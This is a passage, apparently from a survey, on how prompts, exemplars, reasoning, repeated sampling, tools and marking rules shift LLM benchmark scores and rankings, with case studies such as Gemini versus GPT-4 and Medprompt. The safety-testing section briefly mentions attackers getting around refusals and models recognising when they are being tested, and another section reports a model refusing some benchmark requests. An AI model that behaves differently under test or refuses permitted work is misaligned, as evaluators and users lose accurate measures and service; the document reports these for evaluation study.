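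Part of the difference may come from answer format. The BIG-Bench Hard prompts included an example of how to answer, while the LMentry prompts did not, and on LMentry many wordings left models based on LLaMA with less than 5% accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues had also picked the ten LMentry tasks with the lowest published scores. They scored each wording on only 100 questions, so sampling error of up to 10 points either way adds to the instability. Some effects are too large for sampling error to explain. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

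### Estimating scores over a hundred prompts

Running 100 prompts on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes PromptEval, a method that collects a small fraction of these answers and estimates the rest.

The evaluator first spreads the available runs evenly, so that every prompt gets about the same number of questions and every question appears with about the same number of prompts. A statistical model from educational testing, the Rasch model, then gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ:

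P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A prompt with quality 0.5 has a 73% chance of success on a question with difficulty −0.5 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 1.5. The evaluator fits these numbers to the observed answers by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. The estimated score of a prompt on a test with J questions is

estimated score = (sum of observed marks + sum of predicted probabilities for the other questions) / J

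Suppose a model using one prompt answers three of four questions correctly on a 100-question test, and is predicted to get 66 of the other 96 right. The prompt's estimated score is (3 + 66)/100 = 69%. The raw score of 75% would be far less reliable, because the four questions may have been easy. The estimate corrects for this by using question difficulties fitted with answers given under other prompts. Adding information about the prompts, such as whether they contain colons, improves the estimates further.

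Polo and colleagues treat the median of the 100 estimated scores as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. They estimated these figures accurately with the computation needed for two to four ordinary runs, although the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more answers than the median. The method assumes that a better prompt raises the odds of success by the same factor on every question. That is reasonable for changes in layout, but less so for an instruction to reason, which helps much more with equations than with facts.

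They also ran 15 open models on the full MMLU under 100 templates with different layouts. Llama 3 70B Instruct came first under every template. Within single subjects, however, most models' scores varied by about 10 points between their best and worst templates, and different models did well with different templates. A clear leader on a broad average can therefore stay first even when results for individual subjects are unstable.

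### Five prompting methods on seven benchmarks

Those experiments changed the wording or layout of the prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues also varied reasoning and exemplars in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). They ran six models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical benchmarks. Their baseline was a common configuration of Stanford's HELM program, with no exemplars and no request for reasoning. The structured zero-shot prompt put the same instruction into a standard template, and the CoT prompt added a request to reason.

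The last two methods also prompt the model to reason, but they search for a better prompt. BFRS collects training questions that the model answered correctly, tries random combinations of them as exemplars, and keeps the combination that scores best on separate validation questions. MIPROv2 also has a language model write new instructions and searches for the best pairing of instruction and exemplars. Neither search used the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

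| Model | Baseline | Structured zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

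The models averaged 60.5% at baseline, 61.4% with the structured prompt, 66.2% with CoT and 66.3% with the two optimisers. Nearly all the improvement came from asking for reasoning. The optimisers added almost nothing over CoT, even though their prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer than the baseline.

All five columns rank the models in the same order, but the gap between first and last place shrank from 23 points at baseline to less than 14 with chain-of-thought prompting.

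Rankings changed more on individual benchmarks. When each model had its best prompt, the order differed from the baseline on five of the seven. Across all seven, 13 of the 105 model pairs changed places, which corresponds to an average tau of 0.75. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% at baseline but trailed 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3-mini went from 13 points ahead to 0.6 points behind.

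Claude also overtook o3-mini on both benchmarks when the two models used the same CoT prompt, so the ranking could change without a separate prompt for each model. The baseline prompt did not ask for reasoning, which had put Claude at a disadvantage against o3-mini, a reasoning model.

The results on GSM8K are harder to interpret. Qwen3 4B rose from last place to second, with 91.9%, and Claude finished last with 84.0%. Aali and colleagues limited answers to fewer than 200 tokens, which may have cut off the answers of models that write longer solutions. In Verma's tests, a limit of 256 tokens nearly halved a model's score on this benchmark.

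### Paired tests

With their best prompts, Claude scored 80.6% on MMLU-Pro (95% interval ± 2.4 points) and o3-mini scored 78.4% (± 3.1). The intervals overlap, but both models answered the same 1,000 questions, so an evaluator can use the paired test Miller recommends, which looks at the difference on each question.

McNemar's test ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If one model alone was right on b questions and the other alone on c, then the difference divided by its standard error is approximately

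z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose one model scores 78% and another 75% on the same 1,000 questions. If only the first was right on 90 questions and only the second on 60, z is 30/√150 = 2.4, which is significant. If those counts were 230 and 200, z would be 30/√430 = 1.4, which is not. The gap is three points in both cases, but chance could more easily produce it in the second because the models' results differ on many more questions.

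The same test can compare two prompts on one model. Aali and colleagues used it to compare each method with the baseline, pooling the answers of all models on all benchmarks and correcting for the number of tests. CoT and both optimisers did significantly better than the baseline. This shows that reasoning raised scores, but not that any two models swapped ranks. To show a swap, an evaluator would have to compare the two models under each prompt and find that one led significantly under the first prompt and the other under the second.

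### The best of several noisy runs

Taking each model's highest score also biases the scores upward. Suppose five prompts are equally good for a model whose true accuracy is 75%. On a test of 1,000 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results under any two prompts, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average. On MedBullets, a medical benchmark with 308 questions, the bias would be about two points. This bias could account for all of the 1.3 points that o3-mini gained on MMLU-Pro from its best prompt. Because the bias affects every model, it partly cancels out in a ranking, but the remaining noise can still reverse the order of two models with close scores.

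Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show that the best prompt can change with the sample of questions. They tried 20 prompts on three small models, using five random samples of questions from GSM8K and from MMLU. With 200 questions per sample, three to five different prompts came first across the five samples. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones kept changing. They also tried a more cautious rule that favoured prompts with steady scores. On a held-back sample, the prompts chosen by this rule did better than those with the highest average in six of 18 settings and worse in four.

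Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking the chosen prompt on new questions, which removes the bias. An evaluator can choose each model's prompt using one half of a benchmark, then report the scores on the other half.

### A separate optimised prompt for each model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that prompts change rankings, in *Optimization before Evaluation*. They optimised the instruction separately for each of five models from 2024, using revisions suggested by GPT-4o, and tested the models on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. They withheld the models' names for confidentiality. The average tau between the rankings before and after optimisation was 0.23, which means that only about 62% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings.

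Their GSM8K scores, in per cent, show what lies behind one of these values.

| Model | Original instruction | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Five pairs kept their order, four reversed, and one (D and E) was tied to begin with. With ties, the formula becomes

tau = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T)(P + Q + U) )

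where T and U count the pairs tied only in the first or only in the second ranking. Here tau is (5 − 4)/√(10 × 9) = 0.11.

Under the original instruction, the best and worst models were only 13 questions apart on the 300-question test, and each score was uncertain by about four points either way. The original ranking was therefore close to arbitrary, and a small change in scores was enough to rearrange it. The ranking was most stable on a dataset that involved sorting requests to a digital assistant, where tau was 0.95.

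Marking also contributed, because it used the same last-number rule that distorted Cheng and colleagues' first GSM8K results. In one example, Model D worked out the right answer, 91, but ended its sentence with "after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put its final answer at the end. Some of the 12 points that lifted Model D from joint third place to first must have come from this instruction. On extracting data from delivery notes, Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the researchers' example, it returned empty values under the original prompt.

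Other parts of the evidence are weaker. One dataset had only 56 items, and Sadjoli and colleagues tested on some of the items the optimiser had trained on. Most of the MMLU scores they report are identical to their GSM8K scores, so readers cannot check the MMLU results. They also ran each optimisation only once. When they optimised exemplars as well as instructions, Model C's GSM8K score fell from 92.7% to 82.3%. A careful user would have kept the old prompt, so even the optimised scores do not always show the best a model can do.

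### Stable tiers and unstable places

Prompts had a smaller effect in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. *MÖVE* tested 15 models on summarising 850 EU legal documents, using the same three prompts for each model, from a general instruction to a detailed outline of the summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The average tau between prompts was 0.68, so about 84% of pairs of models kept their order.

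Yet some models moved by as many as seven places. The 15 models were spread over 0.242, with an average gap of about 0.017 between neighbours, so a change of 0.034 can carry a model past several others. Most of these moves were in the crowded middle of the table, while the strong and weak groups stayed apart. The prompt effect's 14% share of the spread also depends on which models took part. They ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the same effect would be a much larger share among models of similar quality.

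Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading rankings as broad tiers. Among the 39 models in their question-answering tasks, the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others even under a single prompt.

Newer models are also sensitive to changes in their input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions while preserving their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or irrelevant phrases. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure appears to count any change in order, including swaps between models with almost equal scores. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to the text of a question, such as typos or altered spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by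 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be smaller at higher reasoning settings.

Hua and colleagues traced much of the instability in rankings to how answers are marked. When they compared option probabilities on ARC-Challenge, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open models. Rankings were steadier when a language model judged the answers, but they can also change with the wording of the judge's instructions. When Polo and colleagues reworded the instructions to a GPT-4o-mini judge, the ranking of four similar models changed under 36% of the wordings, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording can swap the top models on some tasks.

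### Choosing prompts to win

Choosing the prompt for its own model gives a developer an easy way to move up a leaderboard. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much this could change the rankings of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and classification. They tested six small models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

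Any of the six models, even bge-small, which was last by default, could come first when one party set all the prompts and gave its favourite the best ones and the rest the worst. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper limit, since developers cannot normally choose their competitors' prompts on a leaderboard. A company could do so, however, when it runs its own comparison with its rivals.

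They also found that most models' published scores were above the median for the prompts they tried. They compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Both can happen without any intent to mislead. For example, a developer may keep the prompt that worked best during development.

### One prompt for all or the best prompt for each

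Evaluators disagree about whether every model should get the same prompt. HELM's developers chose simple, general prompts because they wanted models to work without "model-specific incantations" (quoted in Aali and colleagues). Using the same prompt tests models the way most people use them. It also takes little effort, and anyone can repeat the test without knowing how a developer tuned prompts for its own model.

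Sadjoli and colleagues object that this isn't how companies use models. A company that builds a product usually writes one prompt, tunes it for the chosen model and uses it thousands of times, so it needs to know which model will perform best after tuning. They are also right that a common prompt can favour one model over another, as HELM's baseline favoured o3-mini.

But a tuned score depends on the optimiser as well as the model. Sadjoli and colleagues' scores depend partly on how well GPT-4o's suggestions suited each model. Aali and colleagues also warn that developers could game leaderboards by optimising their prompts, unless evaluators standardise the prompts or report how much searching went into them.

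Mizrahi and colleagues would let the purpose decide. For a single application they recommend comparing each model's maximum score over many prompts, and for a general-purpose model its average. For a product that has to handle many kinds of request, they multiply the maximum by a measure of consistency:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On an LMentry task about rhyming words, Vicuna 13B tied for first place with a maximum score of 0.74 across prompts, but its average was 0.15. Its combined score is the maximum multiplied by one minus the gap between the two, or 0.74 × 0.41 = 0.30. A company with time to find the right prompt might choose this model, but it would probably disappoint someone who types requests in their own words.

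If an evaluator runs every model on the same set of prompts, the median score shows what an ordinary user can expect, and a high percentile shows what careful prompting could achieve with the same number of attempts for each model. PromptEval makes this practical, although its estimates are least accurate for very high and very low percentiles. The set should include prompts that allow reasoning, because in Aali and colleagues' tests this made much more difference than any further tuning.

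## What developers and independent testers report

A developer releasing a model usually publishes one score per benchmark, using settings it chose, next to scores that rivals got with their own settings. Published reports show how much these settings can differ and how the usual ones have changed since GPT-3.

### Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google's public web page showed Gemini Ultra at 90.0%, human experts at 89.8% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. Google noted in a footnote that the earlier models' scores came from different prompting techniques. GPT-4 was given five examples before answering each question, while Gemini Ultra wrote 32 reasoned answers to each question.

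The accompanying report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), has scores for both models under four conditions. OpenAI supplied GPT-4's five-shot score, and Google measured the others itself. These are the MMLU scores, in per cent:

| Condition | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
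| The same vote, with a fallback to the direct answer | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

On a test of this size, the 95% interval for a difference between two such scores is at most about 0.8 points either way. The models were therefore level on direct answers, while GPT-4 led in two of the other conditions and Gemini Ultra led in one. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 under only one of the two prompting methods in the report's main comparison.

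The Gemini Team calls the method in the last row uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 reasoned answers, and the most common one becomes the final answer if its share of the 32 is above a threshold. Otherwise, the final answer is the one the model gives directly. With a threshold of 60%, for example, the most common answer would be used if it appeared 24 times (75%), but the direct answer would be used if it appeared only 14 times (44%). Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions.

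Both models had 32 attempts and their own threshold, so the test was fair in that respect, but Google had devised the method and it helped only Google's model. For the fallback to lift Gemini Ultra from 85.0% to 90.0%, direct answers must have been far more accurate than the vote on the disputed questions. If a fifth of the questions were disputed, direct answers would have to beat the vote by 25 points on those, and the vote would have to beat direct answers by 7.5 points on the rest. The 90.0% is a real result for Gemini Ultra with this procedure, but few users would pay for 32 solutions to a question and sometimes discard them all.

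The same report makes a similar comparison on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. Google reported 62.4% for Gemini Ultra and 56.8% for GPT-4V, the previous best. Gemini Ultra's score came from a vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4V's came from single answers. With single answers, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, so voting accounted for more than half of its lead.

Independent testers soon reversed another of Google's comparisons. Google's table put the smaller Gemini Pro ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, by 71.8% to 70% with five exemplars, but a lead of under two points can easily disappear when someone else writes the prompt. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) puts Gemini Pro slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo and finds that Gemini Pro chose option D far too often.

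### From five exemplars to effort levels

Five exemplars became the usual number for MMLU because the benchmark includes five questions per subject set aside for use as exemplars. HELM and Hugging Face's leaderboard used five in 2023, and most of the rival MMLU scores in Google's table are five-shot. For other benchmarks, Somani (2024), an unfinished research note, lists 11 exemplars for GSM8K, four for MATH, three for DROP and none for HumanEval. It also lists GPT-4's MMLU score as zero-shot, although Google's table labels it five-shot, so people can mislabel scores when they copy them.

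Developers sometimes compared scores obtained by different methods in a single row of a table. On GSM8K, Google compared Gemini Ultra's majority vote over 32 answers (94.4%) with a zero-shot score for Claude 2 (88.0%) and an eight-shot score for Grok 1 (62.9%). GPT-4's 92.0% came from fine-tuning and a prompt with five examples that included reasoning. Yet in the text of its report, Google said GPT-4's score came from the same prompting technique as Gemini Ultra's.

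OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public program for running benchmarks, reflects the move to zero-shot prompts. Its prompts contain a short instruction and a request for reasoning, with no examples on most tests. OpenAI describes few-shot and role-playing prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and argues that its own prompts are closer to realistic use. Its results for DROP, however, still used three examples.

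The same results include ten models from other companies, with scores copied from published reports and the prompt marked "unknown". Gemini Ultra's MMLU score appears there as 83.7%, the five-shot figure from Google's own tests, although Google had advertised a score of 90.0%, also from its own tests.

For reasoning models, OpenAI listed a separate score for each effort level. Between low and high effort, o3-mini rose from 67.6% to 77.2% on GPQA, the harder test, but only from 84.9% to 86.9% on MMLU. The older o1 scored 75.7% on GPQA, so o3-mini was eight points behind it at low effort and slightly ahead at high effort. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the program in July 2025.

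### Scores in 2026 model reports

Developers now publish many of their results in system cards, long reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. According to the blog Digital Applied (2026), the card's scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort with default sampling, unless the card notes otherwise. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from their own reports and did not rerun the tests.

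The effort setting can change the size of a model's lead without changing which model is ahead. Digital Applied reports that the new Claude models scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every level, so Anthropic's lead was about 6 points at low effort and about 25 at maximum. Maximum effort does not always give the best score. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum.

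Tools add another choice. R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, including these on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in per cent:

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
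| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Tools helped the weaker models more, shrinking Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 from 17.6 points to 12.3 and erasing its 2.2-point lead over Mythos Preview. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.8 was level with GPT-5.5 when it worked alone (84.3% against 84.4%), but scored 88.5% when several copies worked together. On a test of command-line work, GPT-5.5's score came from a run with OpenAI's own coding program, Codex CLI. Each of these comparisons reflects both the models and the systems they ran in.

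In a more extreme case in September, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. noze's article about the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a different result from ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize reported 63%, or 99% through a new "provider adapter harness", the software that connects the model to the test.

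noze argues that a score which moves this far with the adapter measures the complete system and not the model in isolation. That is right, but the 63% also came through some connecting layer, so neither figure belongs to the model alone. Anyone comparing GPT-6 Astra with another model needs scores obtained through similar layers, just as a comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 needed the same number of reasoned answers from each.

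### Several meanings of "five runs"

Evaluators can turn repeated answers into a score in several ways. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* sets out a common measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times, the estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts, drawn from the n, are wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right in three runs out of five. Its pass@1 is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, which is simply the average. Its pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and its pass@5 is 1. A majority vote would also give it full marks, while a rule that demands five correct answers would give it nothing.

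Repeated runs can give a steadier estimate of ordinary performance, as in Anthropic's averages, or make the test more generous, as with Google's 32 answers. The RLHF Book lecture adds that more random sampling can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100.

### Independent testers' methods

Independent testers run many models themselves, so they don't need to copy scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, in use in November 2026. The index combines nine tests, and its prompts contain clear instructions but no examples. Each model attempts each question between one and five times, and the score is usually the average. Tool access depends on the test. Models have no tools on a 1,000-question selection from HLE, but on a test of office work they can run code for up to 500 turns without internet access.

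Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under identical conditions, but some settings vary by design. It runs ordinary models at temperature 0 (always taking the most probable token) and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value. Ordinary models can write up to 16,384 tokens, and reasoning models as many as their developers allow. Using the developer's limit avoids cutting off long reasoning, but models can then use very different amounts of computation to reach their scores.

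On GPQA Diamond and its mathematics tests, Epoch AI asks models to reason but gives them no examples, and it uses each model's default temperature. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the individual outputs so readers can check the marking. It gives no credit on that benchmark for answers in the wrong format, so three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

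Refusals can also force testers to decide what they are measuring. Fable 5 refused some requests and handed others to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators choosing between a "pure" test, which tries to isolate Fable 5's own ability, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and handovers. The practical score is more useful to a customer, and the pure score to someone studying progress in AI.

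The table compares the settings behind these results.

| Scores | Exemplars | Reasoning | Answers per question | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard, MMLU, 2023 | 5 | None | None written; the program compared probabilities | None |
| *Gemini*, headline MMLU score, 2023 | Not stated with the score | Yes, with a fallback to a direct answer | 32 | None stated |
| OpenAI, *simple-evals*, to July 2025 | Usually 0 | Requested, or set by effort level | Not stated | None for o3 and o4-mini |
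| Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond | 0 | Requested | Usually 16, averaged | None stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Not stated in the general settings | Maximum effort by default | 5, averaged | Depends on the test |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | 0 | Up to each reasoning model's token limit | 1 to 5, usually averaged | Depends on the test |

### Why base models still get exemplars

Epoch AI tests only instruction-tuned versions of models, but developers of base models have to test them before instruction tuning. These tests still commonly include examples in the prompt, because a base model can fail to recognise the task from the question alone.

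Some developers now test base models mostly without exemplars. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026), a November report on the new base model 801-30B-A3B, covers 13 benchmarks. Eleven are zero-shot, BIG-Bench Hard uses three exemplars, and AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, uses five. Question-and-answer material made up 10% to 32% of the model's training mixture in several stages, which probably helps it handle questions without exemplars. Other base models may have seen less of this material.

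Google's Gemma 4, a rival model, was especially sensitive to the prompt, so the developers tried several prompts and marking methods and reported its highest score on each benchmark. They used the default settings for the other six models. This favoured Gemma 4, but it still came last, with an average of 55.7%.

The exception is more of a problem for comparisons among the other models. Elsewhere in *No Second Run*, the developers show that their own model's scores also depend on the method, and they recommend taking the maximum over several methods when tracking its progress. Doing the same for rivals might have raised some of their scores. The developers write that 801-30B-A3B outperforms Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but the averages are 73.13% and 73.07%. Nemotron would close that gap if it scored 0.8 points higher on one of the 13 benchmarks.

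Their second comparison is more convincing because they fine-tuned six of the base models on the same data before testing them, so trouble with following instructions is less likely to explain any difference. The new model again came second to Qwen3.5.

### Settings that reports leave out

Published reports give the settings a developer chose, but seldom the ones it tried and dropped. If a developer tested five prompts and published the best score, readers might have no way to tell that it had tried the other four. The Gemini Team's appendix is unusual because it includes the score for an ordinary majority vote, 85.0%. Readers need that figure to see that most of the gain over direct answers came from the fallback rule.

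Missing details also make scores hard to reproduce. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. It attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark reports often omit the prompt and temperature. The gap could come from a search for a better prompt or from an ordinary difference in method. System cards and methods pages are therefore good evidence of what evaluators do openly, but cannot show how often developers select the most flattering result.

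### Bringing out dangerous abilities

In safety testing, a score that is too low is usually a more serious mistake than one that is too high. A developer may decide to release a model partly because it did poorly on tests of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the prompts were weak, the model may still have those abilities. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, which covers prompts, exemplars, reasoning, tools and repeated attempts.

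Some models scored below chance in Epoch AI's tests, and such scores could mislead. A score of 13% on GPQA might suggest that a model knows no biology or chemistry, when its main failing was the form of its answers, which would not matter to someone using it for advice.

METR, an independent AI testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both ask evaluators to make a serious effort to elicit an ability before concluding that a model lacks it. This generally means trying different prompts, giving the model suitable tools and enough time, and reading failed attempts to see whether a small obstacle caused them. In their safety frameworks, developers similarly call for tests that come close to what a capable and determined attacker could get out of the model, with some allowance for better methods discovered after release.

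A refusal can also hide an ability, such as planning an influence campaign, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions as well as the standard ones. Helpful-only versions lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic included one in its influence-campaign tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, a single attempt would miss this ability 95% of the time, but someone who can try 32 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has an 81% chance of at least one success. Even after 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the prompt and tools the evaluator used, and the success rate could be much higher with a better prompt.

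Tests of how a model behaves have the same weakness. In its revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advises readers to consider the test results alongside signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

Choosing the best of many prompts inflates scores on a leaderboard, but it is a reasonable precaution in a test for dangerous abilities. It can still exaggerate what a model can do, which might lead a developer to restrict a useful model without good cause.

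## General models with engineered prompts against specialist systems

To improve a language model's performance in one field, developers can train it further on material from that field, or they can leave a general model unchanged and engineer its prompt. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly in medicine, often using the 1,273 four-option test questions in the US section of MedQA. The systems compared usually differ in several ways at once, so a higher score for either approach does not show whether specialisation helped.

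### Med-PaLM and GPT-4 with simple prompts

The first medical language models, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, were small and were trained on biomedical text. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that this training gave models of that generation a clear advantage.

Google then started from much larger general models. The 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, and Google tuned it into Med-PaLM with examples that five clinicians prepared. Med-PaLM 2, a fine-tuned version of the newer PaLM 2, reached 86.5% in 2023. It had both a better base model than Flan-PaLM and medical training, so the 19-point rise cannot be credited to the training alone.

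GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no special medical training. Microsoft researchers deliberately tested it with very simple prompts, and it scored 78.9% zero-shot and 81.4% with five exemplars. Med-PaLM 2 scored about five points higher, but Google had put far more work into its prompts. Clinicians had written the reasoning in the exemplars, and many answers took 44 calls to the model. Google also tried several methods and reported the best one for each dataset.

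### How Medprompt works

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 an elaborate prompting procedure of its own, called Medprompt. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the questions in the benchmark's training set, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks these answers and discards every question that GPT-4 got wrong. The remaining questions, with GPT-4's reasoning, form a pool of exemplars.
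3. For each test question, the program retrieves the five most similar questions from the pool.
4. GPT-4 receives these five exemplars and the test question, with the answer options in random order. It reasons and chooses an option.
5. The program repeats the fourth step until it has five answers, shuffling the options each time, and keeps the most common answer.

Like Liu, Shen and colleagues' method for GPT-3, Medprompt compares questions by their embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for their meanings). For two embeddings u and v, the program computes the cosine similarity:

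similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when the questions have less in common.

The check in the second step removes much of the bad reasoning, but a faulty argument can still lead to the right option. On a four-option question, a random guess would pass a quarter of the time.

Shuffling the options counters some models' bias towards a particular position. Suppose a model is uncertain and tends to choose whichever answer is listed as A. If the order is fixed, most of its five votes may go to the same wrong answer. Shuffling spreads the votes caused by this bias over several answers, so even a slight preference for the right one can decide the result.

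Nothing in the Medprompt procedure is specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt on eight other tests, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, compared with 7.1 points on the medical benchmarks.

### From 78.9% to 90.2%

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA as the prompt became more elaborate.

| Prompt | Answers per question | Accuracy, % |
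|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 78.9 |
| Five exemplars without reasoning | 1 | 81.4 |
| Five fixed exemplars, reasoning by clinicians | 1 | 83.8 |
| Five fixed exemplars, reasoning by GPT-4 | 1 | 86.9 |
| Medprompt: five similar exemplars, reasoning by GPT-4 | 5 | 90.2 |
| Medprompt with 20 similar exemplars | 11 | 90.6 |

GPT-4 did better when the examples in its prompt used its own reasoning than when they used the clinicians' reasoning, which Google had used for Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4's explanations were longer and had smaller steps, and Nori, Lee and colleagues suggest that the explanations may also have suited the model better.

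In a separate ablation, the researchers added the components one at a time. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, while exemplars and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 points each. Medprompt scored 3.3 points more than the prompt with fixed exemplars and GPT-4's reasoning. Voting accounts for 2.2 of those points, so choosing exemplars by similarity probably added only about one. The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend on the order in which they added the components.

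Some of the total rise of 11.3 points may come from a change of model rather than from prompting. According to Microsoft's follow-up study, the first two scores in the table came from the original GPT-4, whereas Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. This could explain why adding GPT-4's reasoning appears to raise the score by 5.5 points in the table but only 3.4 in the ablation.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 3.7 points higher than Med-PaLM 2, making 27% fewer errors, and needed only five calls per question at test time. Nori, Lee and colleagues report record results on all nine medical benchmarks they used, but some margins were tiny. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 led by 82.0% to 81.8%, a difference of one question out of 500, and the two systems tied at 95.2% on MMLU's professional medicine questions.

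Google fine-tuned its model on some of the benchmarks' labelled questions, and Microsoft drew Medprompt's exemplars from them. Perez and colleagues' objection to the label "few-shot" therefore applies to Medprompt, but GPT-4 had no unfair advantage in this respect because both companies used labelled questions.

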